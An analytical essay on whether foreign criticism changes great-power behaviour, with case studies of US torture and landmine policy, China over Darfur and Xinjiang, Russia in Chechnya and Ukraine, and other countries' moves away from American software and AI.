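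European travel changed less, and the figures are easier to misread. Overnight visits from western Europe were 17 percent lower in March 2025 than a year earlier, according to American government data. The timing of Easter may explain part of that drop, since it fell in March in 2024 but in April in 2025, and European visits rose again that April. The euro also gained value against the dollar during the spring, which made American holidays cheaper for Europeans and should have encouraged visits. The exchange rate may therefore have offset some of the protest's effect on European travel, while it had almost no effect on Canadian travel.

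The summer of 2026 is harder to compare with earlier years. The United States hosted most of the football World Cup in June and July, which drew visitors who would not otherwise have come. The war with Iran may have discouraged others from flying.

Changes in retail sales reflect a similar mixture of motives. In March 2025 several Canadian provinces removed American alcohol from the government-run shops that sell most of the country's spirits. The Distilled Spirits Council, which represents American producers, reported that spirits exports to Canada in the second quarter were 85 percent lower than a year before. Many Canadians supported the decision, but they had little chance to buy American spirits once the shops stopped selling them. The provinces were retaliating for tariffs, and the size of the fall shows how much more a government can do than individual shoppers. Surveys in which Canadians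 and Europeans say they avoid American products are weaker evidence, for the reason Pandya and Venkatesan give.

As with the recent fall in opinion of the United States, little of this was a response to shaming, because Canadians had direct reasons to be angry. Foreigners had much less direct reason to stay away over Iraq, and Keohane and Katzenstein found that few did. The comparison suggests that consumers in rich countries will give up American products and holidays when they feel their own country is under attack, but it gives little reason to expect the same when the victims are strangers.

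### Against the size of the American economy

In May 2025 the World Travel & Tourism Council, an industry body, forecast that foreign visitors would spend $12.5 billion less in the United States that year than in 2024. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so the loss comes to

$12.5 billion ÷ $30,000 billion ≈ 0.04 percent

of one year's output, or what the country produces in less than four hours. The industry has reason to stress its losses, and not all of this one came from damage to America's reputation. The calculation also leaves out the hotels' suppliers, who lose business too. Even if these doubled the loss, it would remain below a tenth of a percent.

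A larger loss is possible in principle, though nobody has observed one. If a fall in approval cut exports by 13 percent, as the simplest reading of Rose's estimate implies, the United States would lose about $270 billion of its roughly $2.1 trillion in yearly goods exports. That would be close to 1 percent of output, which any president would notice. Rose does not claim a loss of that size.

No one has shown that losses like these made the United States change a policy. By the summer of 2025, Canadian car trips to the United States had fallen by about a third, and in August the Trump administration raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25 to 35 percent. One of its stated reasons was that Canada had retaliated.

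National totals can understate the political effect, because the losses fall on particular places. Towns near the Canadian border depend on Canadian shoppers, and Kentucky makes most of the world's bourbon. In April 2025 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency that Trump had declared to justify tariffs on Canada, but the resolution did not become law. The four Republicans who voted with the Democrats were both senators from Kentucky and one each from Maine and Alaska, which border Canada. Some of them had opposed tariffs for years, so we cannot attribute their votes to the loss of Canadian customers.

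## Case histories of the United States, China and Russia under criticism

Sales figures and polls can show how much criticism hurt a state, but they rarely show why its leaders changed a policy. Case histories can help because they put events in order. If a government ignores its critics for years and then changes course within weeks of losing in court, the ruling is more likely the cause, even if critics helped to bring the case. A new president, a lost battle or rising costs can also explain a change that campaigners take credit for.

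### Torture and the Abu Ghraib photographs

Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush secretly authorised the CIA to capture and detain suspected terrorists. *Partners in Crime* (Schmidt and Sikkink) counts at least 119 prisoners in the programme that followed. *The Strategic Costs of Torture* (Johnson, Mora and Schmidt, 2016) reports that American interrogators in these years locked some detainees in coffin-sized boxes, kept some awake for over 100 hours and waterboarded others, forcing them to inhale water. In August 2002 the Justice Department defined torture narrowly enough to exclude such methods.

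The CIA tried to avoid outside scrutiny from the start. In March 2002 it was about to capture its first important prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. If it held him on an American military base, it would have to declare him to the Red Cross. Partly to avoid this, it took him to a secret prison in Thailand. The prospect of scrutiny affected where the CIA held him but did not protect him.

In January 2004 an American soldier gave army investigators photographs of guards abusing naked prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad, and in April CBS broadcast some of them. American voters re-elected President George W. Bush that November. Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers over the abuse, none of them a senior commander.

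The Justice Department withdrew its memo on torture in June 2004, after newspapers had obtained it. Jack Goldsmith, who ran the office responsible, already thought the department's legal work on interrogation was badly flawed, so the leak probably hastened a decision that lawyers were moving towards anyway. Schmidt and Sikkink (2019) note in *Breaking the Ban* that torture continued in secret prisons until late 2007. Government lawyers secretly approved waterboarding again in May 2005. But the CIA's last known use of it was in March 2003, a year before the Abu Ghraib photographs were published, so the photographs cannot explain why it stopped.

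### Congress and the secret prisons

In September 2005 Ian Fishback, an army captain, wrote to Senator John McCain that he had spent 17 months trying to find out what standards applied to prisoners. He had also told Human Rights Watch about soldiers beating detainees in Iraq. McCain, who had been tortured as a prisoner of war in North Vietnam, proposed a ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment by any American official. Vice-President Dick Cheney lobbied for an exemption for the CIA, but on 5 October the Senate passed the ban by 90 votes to 9.

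Four weeks after the Senate voted for McCain's ban, *The Washington Post* revealed that the CIA had secret prisons in eastern Europe. In December the House of Representatives also backed the ban, Bush dropped his threat to veto it, and it became part of the Detainee Treatment Act. The Abu Ghraib photographs, a respected senator and a dissenting officer explain the Senate's vote better than the report on the prisons, which came later.

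The Act limited the armed forces to the interrogation methods in the army's manual, but also gave officials legal protection for what they had already done. The CIA suspended its harshest methods while its lawyers studied the new law. The newspaper report had a more direct effect abroad, where one host government told the CIA to close its prison.

CIA officials expected publicity to harm them mainly through Congress. In 2005 the deputy director of the agency's Counterterrorism Center wrote to a colleague that "we either get out and sell, or we get hammered", explaining that members of Congress read the press and could cut the agency's powers and budget. He wrote this privately, so it is fairly good evidence that officials worried most about exposure when it could reach the people who controlled their money.

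### A court ruling and a new president

On 29 June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled for Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's former driver, in his challenge to the military tribunals at Guantánamo Bay. The justices also held that one article of the Geneva Conventions, which forbids torture and cruel treatment, covered the conflict with al-Qaeda. Under American law at the time, violating that article was a war crime, so CIA interrogators now risked prosecution.

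European governments had been making a similar argument about the Geneva Conventions for years, without success. Ten weeks after the ruling, Bush publicly admitted that the secret prisons existed and said he had moved the last 14 prisoners to Guantánamo. He also asked Congress to reduce the legal risk to interrogators, which it did in October. In 2007 he signed an order that let the CIA resume some harsh methods. The agency last used them on 8 November 2007 and held no prisoners after April 2008.

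The ruling therefore changed policy quickly, but the administration recovered part of what it had lost. Fewer countries were willing to host prisons, which probably mattered too. In March 2008 Bush vetoed a bill that would have restricted the CIA to the army's methods, so his critics had evidently not persuaded him.

Both main candidates in the 2008 election opposed torture. On 22 January 2009, two days after taking office, Barack Obama ordered every agency to follow the army's interrogation manual, and Congress made the rule permanent in 2015. Obama argued that the old policies had damaged America's standing and helped al-Qaeda to recruit, so reputation was among his reasons. But the change came from a new leader who had opposed those policies before he became president, so foreign critics did not have to persuade him.

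On the same day, Obama ordered the Guantánamo prison, which held about 240 men, closed within a year. He could end harsh interrogation by himself, but closing the prison meant moving some of its prisoners to the United States, and he needed Congress for that. In May the Senate voted 90 to 6 to refuse the money, and Congress later banned such transfers. The prison was still open in January 2025, though only 15 prisoners remained.

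The two orders are useful to compare because the same president issued them on the same day and foreign governments wanted both. Obama could carry out the first alone, and it succeeded, but the second failed because voters did not want terrorism suspects in their own states and foreigners could offer senators nothing that outweighed that opposition. Some foreign governments did help empty the prison by taking in released men.

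### What America's partners withheld

Schmidt and Sikkink used State Department cables published by WikiLeaks to trace how other governments reacted. Dutch officials raised the legal position of Guantánamo's prisoners at every bilateral discussion of human rights from August 2002 to August 2003, with little apparent effect. By 2004 many European officials were so frustrated that they avoided the subject in formal meetings. The European Union made no public statement on the secret prisons until December 2006, three months after Bush had admitted to them.

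Some governments also withheld help. The Dutch army wanted to send troops to Afghanistan, but ministers feared the reaction at home if a prisoner caught by Dutch soldiers ended up at Guantánamo. Schmidt and Sikkink estimate that this concern held up the deployment for nearly two and a half years. The Dutch parliament approved it in early 2006, after Washington offered further assurances about the treatment of prisoners. Finland's parliament delayed an extradition treaty until 2007. Britain began to require permission for American intelligence flights through its airports, and Ireland imposed new rules on military aircraft at Shannon.

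Alberto Mora, who co-wrote *The Strategic Costs of Torture*, was the US Navy's chief lawyer in 2005. That year an American military lawyer told him that British troops had captured a fighter in Basra and let him go because they had nowhere suitable to hold him and did not trust American or Iraqi forces to treat him humanely. Later that year, military lawyers from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand warned Mora that their countries' cooperation "would continue to decline" as long as the United States used torture.

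Johnson and colleagues wrote their article to argue against bringing torture back, and they list losses without weighing them against the help that other governments kept giving. Fifty-three governments and Hong Kong assisted the CIA programme, and 40 of those governments did more than let its aircraft stop over. The cables are also incomplete, since they include nothing classified as top secret and cover some countries much better than others. They show that partners withheld some cooperation but contain no sign that these losses persuaded Bush to end the programme.

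Courts later made it riskier for other governments to help. The European Court of Human Rights has no power over the United States, but it ruled against Macedonia, Poland, Italy, Romania and Lithuania for their part in the programme and ordered them to pay damages. An Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence for kidnapping a cleric in Milan. Voters also punished some governments. The political scientist Rebecca Cordell found that left-of-centre governments, particularly in democracies, suffered more politically than right-of-centre ones when their part became public.

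The European Court's first ruling came in 2012, too late to affect Bush. It could still discourage European governments from joining another such programme. Courts that cannot bind a great power directly can therefore still constrain it through the partners whose bases, airports and police it needs.

### Did the norm restrain the United States, or did the United States weaken it?

In *The United States and torture*, Risse, Ropp and Sikkink (2013) examine the American case because scholars have long regarded influence over the strongest states as the real test of a norm. They had earlier proposed a "spiral model" of how governments change under pressure. In this model, a government first represses people, then denies doing so, makes small concessions to quiet its critics, accepts the norm in principle and finally obeys it. Critics at home and abroad push it from each stage to the next.

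Parts of the American case are consistent with the idea that criticism restrains powerful states. The Bush administration denied that it tortured anyone, withdrew a memo, accepted a law it had resisted and moved its prisoners. Its efforts at concealment also suggest that the norm against torture had some force. Schmidt and Sikkink observe that the CIA sought protection from prosecution from the programme's first days, which officials probably wouldn't have done if they had expected no objections. According to the National Security Archive's *Torture Report Finally Released*, CIA officers at the secret prisons repeatedly protested, and successive directors overruled them.

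In *Norm regress*, Ryder McKeown reads the same events more pessimistically, arguing that key members of the Bush administration set out to reshape the rule against torture. Most theories of norms described how they arise and spread until people take them for granted, as Duck of Minerva's *Death to Norms* (2012) explains. McKeown added a stage in which a norm loses its hold, even in a country that once promoted it.

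American opinion gives him some support. In a 2014 poll, a majority of Americans thought the CIA's use of torture had been justified, and Donald Trump won the presidency two years later after promising methods worse than waterboarding. In experiments, foreign criticism also made Americans less willing to end torture. But Congress tightened the ban on torture in 2015, so the law can still uphold a norm that is losing public support.

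Schmidt and Sikkink found no general collapse of the norm against torture outside the United States. No state left any of the three main treaties against torture, and the average level of torture worldwide stayed roughly flat after 2000. Governments also became more willing to defend the UN convention. Before 2000 they had rarely objected when new members joined with reservations that weakened it, but 26 countries objected to such reservations afterwards. China, Iran and Syria cited American abuses to deflect criticism of their own, without claiming that torture was acceptable.

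Schmidt and Sikkink found that after 2001 respect for physical integrity rights worsened in the CIA's autocratic partners but showed no clear change in the democratic ones. They compared the 40 active participants with other states in a sample of 168 countries between 1992 and 2011, and the two groups had similar records before 2001. In one model, the decline in the autocratic partners was about 0.3 points on an eight-point scale. Gambia, for example, helped the CIA abduct two men in 2002. Four years later its government secretly held at least 27 people after an alleged coup attempt. When an American official complained, the speaker of Gambia's parliament brought up Guantánamo and said that "such things even happen in developed countries".

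On the eight-point scale, the difference between the estimates for autocracies and democracies is small enough to be due to chance, although the contrast is sharper for disappearances. Countries that joined the programme may also have faced threats that would have made them more repressive anyway. Still, the findings help to reconcile the two readings. American torture seems to have done little harm to the norm worldwide, but more in countries whose security services took part and did not answer to independent courts.

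### A treaty the United States never joined

The United States has moved towards and away from the ban on anti-personnel mines several times. People set off these mines by stepping on or near them, often years after a war has ended. According to FCNL's *Issue Brief US Policy Landmines* (2021), the United States was among the first governments to call for a comprehensive ban. But it wanted an exception for Korea, and did not sign the 1997 treaty when other governments refused to grant it.

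| Year | President | Policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | Aim to join the treaty by 2006 if the military finds alternatives |
| 2004 | Bush | Drop that aim, and keep mines that destroy or deactivate themselves |
| 2014 | Obama | Use none outside Korea, and acquire no more |
| 2020 | Trump | Allow self-destructing mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Biden | Use none outside Korea |
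| 2025 | Trump | Lift the geographic limit again |

Campaigners criticised the United States throughout, so their criticism cannot explain why the policy went back and forth. The party in the White House explains it much better. A commitment that one president makes under pressure can disappear under the next unless Congress has written it into law, as it did with the interrogation rules.

American forces' use of anti-personnel landmines in war changed much less than the policy did. TRT World's *White House announces US to limit use of anti-personnel landmines* reports that they last used these mines in 1991, apart from one incident in Afghanistan around 2002. They fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq under Bush, whose policy allowed some types. Stigma may have held commanders back, as may the objections of allies that had joined the treaty and could not help lay mines. But the mines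 may also have been of little use to an army that moved fast and had other weapons. In 2014 the office of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called them "a valuable tool", according to Just Security's *U.S. Edges Landmine Treaty Path*, although American forces had not used one for more than a decade.

The Korean argument for staying out of the Mine Ban Treaty has also weakened. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, points out that the mines between the two Koreas now belong to South Korea and do not prevent the United States from joining.

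States showed less restraint when mines seemed more useful. Biden had limited American use, but in late 2024, with Russian troops advancing, he agreed to send mines to Ukraine. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the treaty, the first members to do so. *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines. Most of these countries are small and depend heavily on the goodwill of others, yet they feared Russia more than the likely criticism.

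Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, set the current landmine policy in a memo of 2 December 2025. According to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the memo cancelled Biden's restrictions and lets commanders decide where and when to use mines designed to work only for a limited time. The Pentagon was to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days. More than a month after that deadline, Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) still asked him to clarify the rules.

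The letter followed reports that American aircraft had scattered mines near the Iranian city of Shiraz in March 2026. The system, called Gator, can drop both anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, and the treaty bans only the latter. Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'* (2026) quotes weapons experts who identified anti-tank mines in the photographs but saw no anti-personnel mines, though some might have lain undiscovered. So the evidence does not establish that the United States has broken its long habit of not using anti-personnel mines.

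The same pattern may be starting with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) notes that American forces have not used them since 2009 and says the stigma against them has protected the United States as well as others. The Trump administration now plans to invest in them again.

### China, Darfur and the 2008 Olympics

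China has long been a hard case for theories of human rights pressure. *The Persistent Power of Human Rights*, by Risse, Ropp and Sikkink, names its continuing resistance as one such case, alongside the Bush administration's conflict with the norm against torture. As an example of Beijing giving way, campaigners most often cite its conduct over Darfur.

From 2003, Sudan's army and allied militias killed and expelled civilians in the western region of Darfur. China bought most of Sudan's oil exports, sold it weapons and weakened UN resolutions against it. In August 2006 the Security Council approved a UN force for Darfur, with China abstaining. Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, refused to let the force in, citing American behaviour as one of his reasons.

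In March 2007 the actress Mia Farrow and her son Ronan published an article in *The Wall Street Journal* that called the coming Beijing Games the "Genocide Olympics" and criticised Steven Spielberg, who was advising on the ceremonies. Spielberg then wrote to China's president, Hu Jintao. In April a senior Chinese diplomat toured camps in Darfur, and in May Beijing appointed a special envoy. In June Sudan accepted a joint force of the UN and the African Union. China voted for the force in July and sent military engineers.

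China had begun to change its position before the campaign, so these dates make the campaign look more effective than it probably was. China's UN ambassador had helped to negotiate the outline of the joint force in November 2006. Hu had raised the matter with Bashir in February 2007 in Khartoum, where he also offered Sudan an interest-free loan for a new presidential palace. China was courting African governments, which wanted the force, and its oil workers in Sudan would be safer in a calmer country. The Olympic campaign probably sped up a change that already suited Beijing.

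The change also required little of China. Before voting for the force, it made sure the resolution contained no threat of sanctions, and it kept buying oil and selling arms. The peacekeepers arrived slowly, several years after the worst of the killing. Spielberg resigned in February 2008 because he thought China was still doing too little. The Games went ahead that August with dozens of foreign leaders present.

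### Xinjiang after 2017

In 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang began detaining large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps, for reasons as slight as praying regularly or having relatives abroad. Researchers estimate that the camps held a million people or more. When a UN committee questioned China about the camps in August 2018, the Chinese delegation denied that any re-education centres existed.

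Satellite pictures and official building tenders soon made this denial hard to maintain and forced the government to adopt a more defensible story. In October 2018 Xinjiang rewrote its regulations to provide for "vocational training" centres, and its governor described them as a humane way to prevent terrorism. Officials took diplomats and selected journalists around model centres.

In November 2019 news organisations published leaked internal documents, including instructions for preventing escapes from the camps. The next month the governor announced that all the trainees had "graduated". Visiting reporters later found that some camps had closed and that the police had removed many checkpoints and some barbed wire. This was a real improvement for families whose relatives came home.

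Criticism may have contributed, because the announcement came soon after the leaks and within a week of the US House of Representatives voting for sanctions. But the authorities may have decided that the camps had served their purpose. Many detainees moved to prisons or to factory jobs that they could not safely refuse. Official statistics record more than half a million criminal prosecutions in Xinjiang from 2017 to 2022. Arrests had already risen sharply in 2017, before most foreigners knew about the camps, so imprisonment was not simply a way to hide detainees from critics.

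Foreign governments imposed material penalties on China over Xinjiang. The European Union sanctioned four Chinese officials in March 2021. China retaliated against European politicians and scholars, and the European Parliament then froze an investment agreement that Beijing had spent seven years negotiating. Since June 2022, American law has barred goods made in Xinjiang unless the importer proves that they were made without forced labour. China ratified two international conventions against forced labour in 2022, as the Europeans had asked, but continued to deny that any took place.

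China again had a prized event at stake when Beijing hosted the Winter Olympics in February 2022. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia sent athletes but no officials. China responded symbolically, by choosing a Uyghur skier to help light the Olympic flame, but made no visible change in Xinjiang before the Games. That October, it blocked a UN debate on the region.

The main difference between the two Olympic campaigns seems to be what critics asked for. Over Darfur, they wanted China to press another government to admit peacekeepers. Over Xinjiang, they wanted the Communist Party to relax its control over part of China, where it believed it was fighting separatism and terrorism. China was also much richer by 2022 and needed the Games less to prove its standing.

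### Russia in Chechnya

Russia fought two wars against separatists in Chechnya, a mainly Muslim republic in the Caucasus. During the first, from 1994 to 1996, Russian television showed the ruins of Grozny, the capital, and soldiers' mothers travelled to the front to bring their sons home. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, suspended Russia's application to join. It resumed the application within eight months and admitted Russia in February 1996, while the war continued.

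President Boris Yeltsin agreed to a ceasefire three weeks before he faced re-election that summer. Fighting resumed after he won, and he made peace after Chechen fighters recaptured Grozny in August. The election and the defeat explain these decisions far better than the mild pressure from abroad.

The second Chechen war began in 1999, after bombings in Russian cities that the government blamed on Chechens, and most Russians supported it. Troops levelled much of Grozny, and men disappeared after troops swept through villages. In April 2000 the Council of Europe's assembly took away the Russian delegation's votes, but restored them nine months later. The UN Commission on Human Rights criticised Russia in 2000 and 2001, then rejected a similar resolution in 2002 by 16 votes to 15.

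Western governments had become more sympathetic to Russia by then, because Vladimir Putin had supported the United States after the September 2001 attacks. According to a cable cited by Johnson and colleagues, the State Department received intelligence in January 2002 that Russia was "carefully studying" how America treated detainees, looking for precedents it could use in Chechnya. America's own conduct made its criticism of Russia less credible at a time when it was also becoming less willing to criticize.

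Russia made some concessions to criticism of its conduct in Chechnya. Putin appointed a human rights representative for the region and let European experts work in the representative's office. In March 2002 the Russian commander ordered soldiers to identify themselves during sweeps, though many ignored the order. From 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in more than 200 cases from Chechnya. Russia usually paid the compensation but almost never punished anyone for the abuses. The payments cost little, but prosecutions would have threatened the army and the local forces that Russia relied on to hold the region.

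### Russia in Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, other governments responded in three ways that together went far beyond the penalties they had imposed over Chechnya.

On 2 March 2022, 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and only five voted against. Russia lost its seat on the Human Rights Council in April. The votes gave some legitimacy to other measures against Russia, but Russia continued its attacks.

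Western countries also imposed sanctions. They froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut off many exports to Russia and stopped buying most Russian oil. Russia's economy shrank by a little over 1 percent in 2022 and grew again in 2023, partly because China and India bought the oil instead. The sanctions made the war more expensive for Russia, but it could still afford to fight.

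The third measure was to arm Ukraine. By January 2025 the United States alone had provided about $66 billion in military aid. Russia's largest retreats resulted from military setbacks rather than from condemnation or sanctions. Russian troops left the area around Kyiv in the spring of 2022 after failing to take the city, and the world learned of the killings in the suburb of Bucha only as the troops withdrew. They abandoned the city of Kherson that November, after Ukraine had used American rockets to damage the bridges used to supply them.

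Partners that Russia needed may have restrained it from using a nuclear weapon. In the autumn of 2022 American officials feared that Putin might use one. Xi Jinping publicly opposed nuclear threats that November, and Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, later said he had reason to believe that China had told Russia not to use nuclear weapons. This fits Terman's argument that friends have the most influence. But the United States had also privately threatened severe consequences, and a nuclear strike might not have helped Russia on the battlefield. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether Putin seriously considered one.

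The International Criminal Court's warrant for Putin's arrest, issued in March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children, had a smaller effect. He stayed away from a summit in South Africa that August because South Africa, as a member of the Court, would have had to arrest him. In September 2024 he visited Mongolia, which is also a member, and its government did not arrest him.

Governments punished Russia more over Ukraine than over Chechnya mainly because Ukraine is a sovereign state and its neighbours feared they might be next. Putin may not have expected such a strong response, since the sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 were fairly mild. If he expected the same again, the penalties of 2022 could not have deterred him. Once the war had begun, retreat would have endangered his hold on power, and the sanctions were not heavy enough to outweigh that risk.

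### What the partial successes share

| Case | What the state changed | What it refused to give up | Who could withhold something it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA torture | Ended the methods and later banned them by law | Guantánamo, and immunity for officials | Congress, the Supreme Court, host governments |
| Anti-personnel mines | Hardly used them after 1991 | The right to use them | Allies inside the treaty |
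| Darfur | Backed a peacekeeping force | Oil purchases and arms sales | Olympic guests, African governments |
| Xinjiang | Closed or renamed many camps | Mass imprisonment and tight control | Western buyers and investors |
| Second Chechen war | Paid compensation | The war, and protection for its forces | Western governments, which withheld little |
| Ukraine | Withdrew from some areas after military setbacks | The war | Western governments, China, India |

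Domestic opponents mattered most when they held formal power. American senators and judges could change the law, while government critics in China and Russia had no such means. A free press and an election helped make the first Chechen war politically damaging for Yeltsin, and Putin took control of national television early in the second war.

Pressure through events a state prized or partners it needed had less effect. The Olympics gave campaigners some influence over China's policy on Darfur but no detectable influence over its policy in Xinjiang. Russia lost most of its trade with Europe but kept fighting in Ukraine. In both countries, critics achieved more when their demands did not threaten the government's control at home or its main aim in a war.

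The idea that great powers give way when the stakes are low is hard to test, because whatever a government gave up tends to look unimportant afterwards. The CIA warned the White House that ending its interrogation programme would cause "loss of life, possibly extensive". If officials believed this, they saw the stakes as high, yet Congress and the courts restricted the programme anyway. Researchers would have to judge the stakes from what leaders said and spent before the outcome, then check whether the low-stakes cases ended in more concessions.

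These cases are also famous, which makes them an unrepresentative sample. Hafner-Burton and Ron's *Seeing Double* (2009) contrasts case studies, which tend to be optimistic about human rights campaigns, with statistical work, which tends to be more sceptical. As a hypothetical example, suppose critics run 100 campaigns against great powers and succeed in 5. If all 5 successes become famous but only 5 of the 95 failures do, a scholar who studies the famous cases will find a success rate of 50 percent instead of 5 percent.

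Famous cases can also make shaming look less effective than it is, because an abuse that a government decides against rarely becomes famous. In early 2017 the Trump administration drafted an order to review whether the CIA should reopen secret prisons, then backed away from parts of it. Trump had said that James Mattis, soon to be his defence secretary, impressed him by arguing that torture worked less well than winning a prisoner's trust. Schmidt and Sikkink point to other obstacles, such as the European rulings, the Italian convictions and a lawsuit against two psychologists who had designed the CIA's methods. These all resulted from the earlier exposure, and may have done as much as Mattis to prevent a second programme.

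## How other countries respond to American dominance in AI today

American companies supply much of the AI, cloud computing and office software that other democracies use. If a bad reputation hurts a state that leads in AI, some foreign customers should already be leaving or demanding better terms. Some have begun to leave, but so far they have mostly replaced email and word processors, not AI.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

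In early 2025 Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the EU, the U.S. and China to regulate AI effectively. The medians below come from *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) and, for people's own countries, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*.

| Regulator | Trust it | Do not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% |
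| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Trust in the United States to regulate AI varied widely between countries. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted it, while most European publics did not. Americans were divided, with 44 percent trusting their country and 47 percent not.

A low score is hard to interpret because the question was about regulation. Someone in Germany might distrust the United States because its laws leave AI companies fairly free, without fearing what the American government would do with AI. But people's answers were closely related to their general opinion of the United States. In Turkey, 57 percent of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those who did not. In a country with those rates, if the share of people who liked the United States fell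 by 20 points and the rates stayed the same, overall trust would fall by 0.20 × 45, or 9 points.

Opinion of the United States has since fallen in many countries, but there are no comparable new figures on AI. Stanford University's AI Index Report 2026 still used Pew Research Center's 2025 medians, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, and Pew's June 2026 survey on AI covered only Americans. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) describes a poll by the British firm Public First in which people in much of the world saw China as the leading AI power, though people can think China is ahead without trusting it.

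Trust in the European Union doesn't give buyers much of an alternative, since few of the leading AI companies are European.

### The prosecutor's email

Distrust harms the United States only when buyers act on it. Several European governments began looking harder for alternatives to American software after a dispute over one man's email account.

Under the American sanctions on Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, anyone who gave him "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his email. Court staff said Microsoft had cancelled his address (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

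Microsoft did not comment at first. Two weeks later, it said it had been in touch with the Court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never suspended its services to the Court (Microsoft, 2025). The company confirmed that Khan had lost his account but did not say who closed it. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated that Microsoft had not stopped serving the Court (Techzine, *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*).

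In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told a British parliamentary committee that "it was the ICC's decision to terminate", according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). Martin Wrigley, an MP, objected that Khan would hardly have chosen to stop using his own account. Milward answered that the Court could switch its own users on and off. Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct an inaccuracy in this evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of a report in The Register.

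It is still unclear who closed the account. A foreign ministry that runs on Microsoft software would have reason to worry either way, because an American order about one person cut him off from a service he needed for his work in The Hague. Other sanctioned officials have lost more. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the Court, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and Expedia had cancelled his hotel booking in France.

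### How the Court left Microsoft

The Court had come to rely on American technology without much debate. Herman von Hebel, who became its chief administrator in 2013, recalls in *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* that the nationality of suppliers was not yet an issue. In 2022 the Court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company whose software stores and analyses evidence.

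In October 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, a free and open-source package from ZenDiS, a company owned by the German government. The change covered about 1,800 workstations, according to heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*. That December a deputy prosecutor told a meeting that the Court was still seeking alternatives to Microsoft's cloud, Middle East Eye reported. The Court was still a Microsoft customer in early 2026.

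The Court's procurement notices show that the change went beyond office software. In March 2026 it invited suppliers to express interest in providing an open-source system for its library, and in May it did the same for support for two versions of the Linux operating system and an open-source database, according to the ICC's *EOI 134930 SUSE, Ubuntu and Postgres Support Licences* (2026). Such notices come before a contract, so they show only what the Court meant to buy.

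By 25 September 2026 the Court had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to the Dutch news agency ANP on Nieuws.nl. Geert-Jan Knoops, a defence lawyer at the Court, said instead that Microsoft had ended the relationship, according to Aliyeva's *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC*. If ANP is right, Microsoft lost a customer that no longer felt safe relying on an American company. Knoops's account would mean that Microsoft dropped the Court, presumably because it feared the sanctions that Washington was preparing against the whole institution.

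European suppliers may also withdraw their services because of American sanctions. ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, also dropped its contracts with the Court for fear of sanctions, according to the Russian trade site CNews. The Court's draft budget for 2027 sets aside a little over €1 million to keep its computer systems running, partly by moving to services outside American jurisdiction. CNews took that figure from the Russian state agency TASS, and the figure needs confirming because Russia has its own dispute with the Court.

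### What governments have bought, built and banned

Governments usually describe their plans to rely less on foreign technology as "digital sovereignty". The table separates completed changes from trials and promises.

| Customer | Change | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Schleswig-Holstein, a German state | Moved over 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's email system | Completed in October 2025 |
| International Criminal Court | Replaced Microsoft's software | Reported complete in September 2026 |
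| Netherlands | Is building a new digital workplace for officials | Trials in eight municipalities, first stable version due at the end of 2027 |
| Switzerland | Is testing openDesk as a replacement for Microsoft | Trial |
| France | Will replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with its own video service by 2027 | Announced in January 2026 |

News reports often make these changes sound more advanced than they are. Most Dutch officials still use Microsoft's products, despite the headline of the source for the Dutch entry, Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft*. The German federal government still buys Microsoft licences, although the same article claims that Germany has already left Microsoft. The state of Schleswig-Holstein largely has. The Swiss government is only testing whether it can manage without the company, according to Kobie (2026) in *Switzerland edges away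 from Microsoft with OpenDesk trial*.

Plans for AI itself involve much more money, but they may not reduce dependence on the United States much. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres. Most of their chips would probably come from Nvidia, an American company.

Democracies have used bans mainly against Chinese AI. In early 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices. European regulators have investigated and fined American chatbot companies, but governments that distrust Washington have generally kept using American AI.

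### American AI kept growing

OpenAI reported that 400 million people used ChatGPT each week in February 2025, and 800 million in October. The increase is larger than the American population, so many of the new users must live abroad. Favourable opinion of the United States fell in many countries over the same months.

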